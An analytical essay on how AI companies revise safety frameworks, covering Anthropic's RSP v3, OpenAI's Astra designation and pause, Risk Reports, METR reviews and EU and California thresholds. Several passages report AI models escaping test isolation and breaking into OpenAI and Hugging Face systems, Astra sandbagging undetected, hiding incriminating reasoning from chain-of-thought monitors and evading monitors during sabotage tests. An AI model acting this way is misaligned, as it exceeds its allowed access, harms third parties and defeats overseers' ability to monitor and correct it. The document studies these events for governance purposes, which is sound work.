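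The May revision tightened one threshold in one respect and loosened it in another. In version 3.0, a model reached the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. Under the new text, the disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, which is much harder than helping a team. Anthropic explained only that the new wording better tracks the danger it is concerned about. The text doesn't supply the facts about weapons-making needed to tell whether a given model is more or less likely to reach the new threshold than the old one.

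### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's reasons are better than the summary "it dropped its promise" suggests. It had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold, and that it would then protect the model and use the evidence to alert everyone else. Instead, its models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so Anthropic can't prove that the risk is high either.

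Better evidence takes time to gather, and more powerful models are available by the time a large study ends. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the danger was low, and that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A company that halted under that uncertainty would have a weak case for asking others to halt, and Karnofsky thinks most people would see it as crying wolf.

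The collective-action argument is that the public's safety depends on the total risk from everyone's models, so a unilateral pause could make the world more dangerous. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses the money, staff and influence it might have used to make the others safer. This argument assumes that the others would carry on regardless and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces more risk than it creates by speeding up the race. The policy establishes neither claim, and anybody who rejects the second will reach the opposite conclusion.

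The old rules may also have damaged the assessments themselves by making it harder for the company to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications, and Karnofsky writes that the company's risk assessments seemed subject to distorting pressure. Later events give this some support. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration was easier to make because it led to much less under version 3, which calls for a set of planned security and monitoring measures and perhaps an outside review, but does not require the company to stop unless one of the competitor scenarios applies.

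Karnofsky's broader complaint is that rigid promises waste effort. Still, he believes Anthropic would not have made a model hard to trick into giving weapons advice without something like the old policy, because the work required many departments, most of which had other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. On security, he says the ASL-3 standard concentrated attention on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's network, which make it slow to steal a large file. Meanwhile, the company may have neglected duller work that protects against many kinds of attack. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting and vague that staff could either work on projects unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

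### What people say they were told

Much of the anger over version 3 was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Another critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He said that when he pressed them about vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, they answered that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

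Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change and agreed that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and that its text had always allowed for rivals who made no similar promise. In later exchanges he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and couldn't recall encountering such assurances himself. The critic who had the dozen conversations accepted that Karnofsky's own statements to him had been clear and consistent. This is plausible, because Karnofsky's 2024 primer did suggest an escape clause. But it doesn't answer the complaint about what other employees said, and the first sentence of version 2.2 supports the critics.

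Karnofsky also said that he had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first attempt and expected large changes. His critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned, but to keep the if-then promise, because they thought the promise made the policy worth having. In terms of the policy layers described earlier, they thought Anthropic had treated the delay as fixed and the safeguards as open to change.

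A few critics criticized the reasoning instead. One argued that a developer stops being the cautious one, whatever it calls itself, once it matches the speed of its most reckless rival. Others objected that Anthropic treats the political climate as beyond its control, when a company of its size could help to change it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. They also noted how much money Anthropic's leaders and early employees stood to make. Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, which doesn't make his arguments wrong but is a reason to want people with less at stake to check them.

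Karnofsky thinks these policies work mainly through embarrassment, because a company will try hard to avoid falling short of a standard it has publicly set. But he also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. If they did, a company about to fall short could revise the standard and escape most of the embarrassment. Karnofsky does say that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but the company supplies the reasons, and it has to find convincing ones only if people presume that a change is bad.

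### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They still see dropping the pause commitment as a real loss. Breaking that commitment by releasing a model would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will draw much less. A pause could also have been a credible warning. They worry less about the change than others do, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

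They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, honoured it and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in exchange. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

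Their criticisms mostly concern promises Anthropic could have made without much competitive harm. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation than it was. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its transparency.

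Williams and Freund also noticed that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its categories and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation, but they guess that the company no longer thinks these risks are likely to be catastrophic. Cyber capability was still missing from the thresholds in July, three months after AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

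### Who may change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must log the differences and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The company does not need a specific reason to change the policy. The closest thing to a limit on reasons applies to the Roadmap, even though its goals were never binding.

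Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise provides for a yearly update, and for an earlier one if the company has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, is no longer adequate. The review draws on research, test results and the company's record of compliance. That is the closest any of the three comes to specifying in advance what evidence should lead to a change.

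| Framework | Who decides on changes | Grounds for a change | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None required | Anthropic may proceed, and explains its reasons in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Yearly review of whether the text is still sufficient | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
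| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company, after an internal review | Yearly review, or earlier doubts about adequacy or compliance | Since February 2025, the company has treated some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry |

OpenAI's clause about competitors is the most carefully drafted of the three. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, which a general appeal to competition would not do, but the limit is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. The only penalty is publicity,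 and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

Google DeepMind took a position like Anthropic's a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, the company explained that some safeguards are much less valuable unless everyone adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It drew far less criticism than Anthropic, probably because it had never encouraged people to think its commitments were binding.

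All three companies can avoid the conditions in their competitor clauses by amending their frameworks, and none has to publish an estimate of the added risk before an amendment takes effect. By contrast, a court made American agencies analyse the consequences before they could stop surveying for rare species. Anthropic provides some of this analysis afterwards. Its Risk Reports must discuss changes in its safeguards and what they mean for the overall risk, and the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

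### Learning, competition and changes nobody can classify

Some of these revisions look like corrections from experience, because they fix a fault that someone found and do little to benefit the company. The companies themselves attribute others to competition. A third group could have either cause.

| Likely cause | Changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Dropping fixed tests in 2024; clarifying "two years of progress" in April 2026; giving the Trust control over reviewers | Tests had gone out of date, readers had found an ambiguity, and the Trust's new powers restrict Anthropic |
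| Competition | Widening the escape clause in 2024; moving state-level security into the recommendations in 2026 | The clause names competitors, and Anthropic attributes the new structure to a collective-action problem |
| Unclear | Doubling the testing interval; excluding insiders; removing AI R&D-4; dropping nuclear, radiological and cyber risks; showing the full report to fewer staff | Each made the policy easier to comply with, and each has a respectable justification or none on record |

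Timing is less useful than it seems for judging the changes in the unclear group. Anthropic excluded insiders in the month it first had to meet the standard, and removed the lower research threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. That timing is consistent with a company loosening its rules to avoid their requirements, but also with one correcting a mistake. People usually discover that a threshold is badly drawn when a model gets close enough to test it, which is also when the requirements triggered by crossing it become a burden.

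The stated reasons don't settle why a framework changed, because the company writes the changelog and can leave out motives it would rather not mention. Even sincere insiders may disagree. Version 3.0 describes its new approach as a response to a collective-action problem. Karnofsky, who led the drafting but was giving his own views, writes that the revision was primarily meant to fix design flaws and that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Under the official account, the central change was a response to competition, while under Karnofsky's, much of it came from learning.

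Older documents would help more than further study of the published ones. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Proposals dated early 2025 would show that the idea came well before Opus 4.6 made the lower threshold awkward, though not before Anthropic's leaders could foresee such models.

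## Observed conduct: what companies did when models reached a threshold

Holding back a nearly finished model is far more expensive for a company than rewording a threshold, so its decisions about such models are better evidence of how seriously it takes its commitments than the wording of its thresholds. Only a few of these decisions are public in any detail, and most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves.

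### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it did not claim that Opus 4 had reached it. Its policy required it to treat an uncertain case as if the model had reached the threshold. It did rule out the next threshold up. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the new safeguards because it was confident that Sonnet 4 didn't need them.

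The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help with such a weapon. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls against theft, such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive access. It later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the standard had proved feasible and that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers.

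This is largely what an if-then commitment should produce. A model came close to a threshold, the developer was unsure whether it had been reached but acted as if it had, and the safeguards were ready on the day of release. But because they were ready, Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its commitment and releasing Opus 4 on schedule. The case supports Karnofsky's belief that a threshold can get safeguards built, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have delayed the release if the work had run late.

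Anthropic's security standard brought it closest to having to choose between holding back a model and breaking its policy. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. If Karnofsky is right that stopping such insiders was unrealistic in the time available, Anthropic would have faced that choice under a strict reading of the old text. Under a looser reading, the new footnote excluding them only clarified what the standard already meant.

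Anthropic also took almost a year to close a gap in its protection against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted the company's disclosure of this gap in its August 2026 report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers for training. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, testing models for weaknesses.

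The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any reviewer. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it, and 62 from other sources.

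These numbers are fairly reassuring about what the contractors did, although they depend on one AI model's review of a very large archive. They are less reassuring about the commitment, because the safeguard Anthropic had declared active was missing for eleven months from a channel that tens of thousands of people could use.

### OpenAI's Astra, date by date

OpenAI's test began with an accident involving other models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards to see its full extent. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026.

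OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

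On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that staff had not yet moved to more secure systems. Other training continued on a smaller scale.

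OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Nobody outside the company knows how much of those 27 days was delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

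The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new ways through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

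### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was in force throughout. Its rule for a model at the Critical cyber level is one sentence, and other sections add duties that begin earlier or continue later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Relevant wording in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls and let the rest continue | Models "forecasted to reach" Critical require additional safeguards during development |
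| 18 August | Kept its largest training run on hold while smaller training continued | "Halt further development" at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risks during development |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical |
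| 3 September | Released Astra | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI's posts never describe a halt to all work on Astra. Anyone who reads the halt rule literally and thinks it applied from 7 August will conclude that the company did less than it had promised.

OpenAI has two possible answers under this wording. First, the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September the company had said only that it couldn't rule this out. Second, the duty ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which can take much less time than building them. By the day OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it also considered the safeguards sufficient. On this reading, Astra was never officially Critical without adequate safeguards, so the duty to halt never applied.

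That reading is legalistic but hard to refute from the text, and it exposes a weakness in the rule. The framework leaves the designation to judgment based on all the available evidence, so a developer can avoid the duty altogether by waiting to designate a model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter, because it treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not rule that out.

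OpenAI's conduct fits much better with the framework's section on models that may soon become Critical, which calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards, not a halt. The restart on 28 August is the hardest step to reconcile with that section. The runs OpenAI had held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the company resumed training successors to a model it was about to declare Critical. It wrote that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. These may well have been enough, but outsiders had no published standard to compare them with.

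Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards. None of the company's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions the group, so readers can't tell from them whether it recommended the restart or whether the leadership overruled anyone.

### What the threshold caused

Press coverage tended to present the pause as an application of the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were.

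OpenAI's formal finding about Astra cannot have started the two-week pause. The company described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, two days before the finding. Early test results may already have worried the staff by then. *Path to Astra* also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident.

Other measures are easier to assign, because OpenAI dated them or because they cover models that the Critical rule doesn't.

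| Measure | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | Hugging Face | OpenAI did this immediately after the incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face | The pause began before the finding about Astra |
| Monitoring tool use in training and tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly Hugging Face | OpenAI rates Sol below Critical |
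| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Threshold | OpenAI announced this with the finding |
| Monitoring all other tool use by Astra | Threshold | OpenAI dates the requirement to 7 August |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both | OpenAI cites the two developments together |

The threshold therefore had some effect on what OpenAI did, but the accident had at least as much, and OpenAI responded to the accident before any threshold required it to.

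The accident also happened during a test, a setting the framework covered poorly. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had warned that models able to get past sandboxes and monitors could undermine its control of every other risk, but it attached the matching safeguard to large-scale internal deployment at the High level, one below Critical. Its monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. The company later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which it had reduced for the test to measure how dangerous the models were, would have prevented the incident.

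### Standards written in August

In April 2025, OpenAI put off specifying safeguards for Critical models because it expected to update its framework before such a model arrived. The model arrived before the update, so the company had a few weeks to decide what a Critical standard should contain, with the model still unreleased and at least one rival close behind.

The framework already listed the general kinds of safeguard, such as training models to refuse, limiting access to trusted users and having other AI systems watch for trouble. OpenAI had also strengthened its protections against hacking with each release since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The new measures were stricter rules for isolating research work, the extension of monitoring to nearly all training and testing with tools, and conditions for restarting the large run.

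One rule has the kind of detail that the framework had lacked. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a well-made decision trigger because it specifies an event, a deadline and a response that doesn't require proof that the danger is real. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so the rule will be expensive to maintain.

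OpenAI also invented a test after the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had gone wrong and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These are large improvements, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give the scores that Astra needed for release. Without a pass mark fixed beforehand, readers can't tell whether the model is good enough.

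Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also points out that it is hard to tell from such scores whether training has improved a model's behaviour or merely taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed a problem with one of its main safeguards. The company's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI stressed that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer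 safety rules than Sol overall. Still, the company expanded its monitoring in August and then released a model in September that was better at evading it.

OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework. Its reasons suggest that the framework's structure was part of the problem. The framework sorts models mainly by what they can do, whereas the incident depended on how the models behaved and how well the company contained them. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and it promised to bring alignment, monitoring and security together in a revised text.

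Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun by then, but by early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a new framework. Its announcement of the Critical designation still linked to the April 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It may preview the new structure, but it covers current practice and makes no commitment about the next model.

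For its highest threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework had the same gap as the environmental plans that Ruhl and Fischman criticised. OpenAI did better in one respect than the agency that never defined its criteria for feeding elk, because it produced actual controls under pressure and described many of them. But it chose those controls after it knew which model they would affect, which pre-negotiated triggers are meant to prevent.

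### Reactions to a partial pause

Outside reactions were mostly favourable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that the pause was a positive sign and could guide later decisions. In her view, a slowdown should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, not for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing a misaligned model, but he warned that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify inside a company.

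Freedman also argued that, without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Several leaders of its safety work, including the head of safety systems, had recently gone. If he is right, employees can make a promise harder to break than embarrassment alone might. They also see more than the public does. But a company could gradually lose this check as the people most likely to object leave.

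OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether a pause was necessary. Four days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious, and that neither company was stopping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the slowdown as what the company had always said it would do if capabilities outran safety.

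Anthropic soon changed its position. Its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. By late September, according to Cotra, both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of its internal agents and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running them with weaker protections. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Neither company's published thresholds required the other to slow down, so they probably slowed at similar times more because of similar accidents and public pressure than because of any conditional promise.

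*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, one of which was that it had given up its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Claude Mythos and filtering biological requests aggressively. He conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better.

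Amodei's list deserves some weight because costly actions are better evidence than assurances. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. The reply shows that Anthropic sometimes chooses to give up money for safety, but Calvin's complaint was that the policy no longer requires it to.

### Disclosure in place of fixed limits

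Anthropic's current policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, so the quality of those reports now matters more than whether the company obeys a halt rule. The August 2026 report includes much that a company protecting its image would have left out. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", and disclosed an unreleased internal model and the eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources.

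A company can disclose a great deal and still misjudge the overall risk. In October, METR tested Anthropic's conclusion about that risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

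METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability is an uncomfortable basis for a low rating because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

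Anthropic had listed some of the same weaknesses in its report. It acknowledged that models might have more hidden ability and recognise tests more often than it believed, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The disagreement was therefore more about how much confidence the facts justified than about the facts themselves.

In the review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful member of the public would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even though Anthropic had stated nothing false.

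*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case involving the speed of AI research, comparing the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It considered that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it made an estimate close to two look clearly below two, and a factor of two matters under Anthropic's own threshold.

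For its November review of the automated-research threshold, METR had much better access, including the private report and a large amount of other internal data. But the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and to list the kinds it could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence supports more than one interpretation.

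Outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. But METR's criticism in October led to no automatic delay or new safeguard, because Anthropic's policy does not make either depend on a reviewer's opinion. Under this policy, outsiders argue about how well the company has explained a decision it has already made, rather than about whether it can proceed, as they would under a fixed limit.

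### Scoring companies on their promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights.

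OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because companies have good reasons to keep security details private and the rubric gives no credit for measures that outsiders can't see. The main recommendation was therefore that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

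The score is useful for comparing openness across an industry, but it predates the hardest tests of companies' promises. Most of the White House promises concern activities, such as testing models or sharing information, that a company can carry out without giving up a release. Readers cannot tell from any of the 16 scores what a company would do if keeping a promise meant losing a month to a rival. Companies also publish their own accounts. Anthropic (2026), for example, maintains a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which is helpful for finding documents but is a self-assessment.

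Case studies like those of Opus 4 and Astra are better suited to that question, but there are too few of them to estimate how often companies keep their word. The available cases are also a biased sample. A developer that decides its model is just below a threshold usually has little to announce, so a wrong decision may never become a case study. Suppose ten models come close to a threshold, and developers decide that four have reached it and six have not. Outsiders will study the four, where the companies acted, and may conclude that thresholds nearly always work.

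The known cases show that a frontier company can slow down for safety, since OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. They also show that a written threshold does not guarantee the response its text describes. It remains unknown whether a company would wait six months, or stop while a rival was about to overtake it.

More scoring would not necessarily uncover the failures that matter most. Under a rubric based on public disclosures, Anthropic would have received credit for its biological safeguards throughout the eleven months when contractors could work without them, because it had announced the safeguards and outsiders could not see where they were switched off.

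## Laws and bills: fixed duties with standards that can be revised

A law can give someone outside a company the right to check whether an announced safeguard is running, and it can penalize the company for breaking a promise. It is also much harder to amend than a company policy, so legislators have to decide in advance which parts will need changing and who may change them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all tried to do this in laws on frontier AI. The texts show who holds which powers but not how they will be used, and most of the powers are too new to have a record.

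### The European threshold and the power to move it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Computation is a useful measure because developers can count it and can usually predict it before training starts. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

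Different people can change different parts of these rules:

| Part of the rules | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The duties | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | New legislation, on a proposal from the Commission |
| The 10²⁵ line | The Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period |
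| Whether a particular model is covered | The Commission | It can add a model below the line, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it is not a systemic risk |
| The Code of Practice | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, working with developers and outside experts | Periodic review |
| A company's safety framework | The company | Its own assessment, at least once a year |

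A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes using powers the legislators have given it. The Act names the kinds of developments that should lead to a new threshold, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But it specifies no value or event that would oblige the Commission to act, so the Commission has more discretion than it would under a decision trigger.

The Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to everyone, and a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. A signatory must write a safety framework and reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. If it changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business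 days. The Code's drafters envisaged a review of the Code at least every two years, but the Act only asks the AI Office to encourage such reviews as technical standards emerge.

The EU AI Act is more adaptable than early critics expected. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, complained that policymakers write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years. General-purpose models took off while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and Reuel and Undheim argued that negotiators could add a clause for these models only because of that timing. They wanted binding minimum standards that regulators would keep revising, because they thought voluntary guidance would not be enough.

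They gave the 10²⁵ threshold as one of their main examples of a rule bound to go out of date. They were wrong that the Act had no provision for updating it, because Article 51 of the final text gives the Commission that power. They also suggested that the law specify criteria that would force a review, and the Act still has none.

### Why training compute can mislead

Reuel and Undheim also asked what would happen if better algorithms sharply reduced the computation needed for an advanced model. Anthropic partly answered this in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic staff confirmed that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first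 stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

The disclosure matters because California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. By that definition, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

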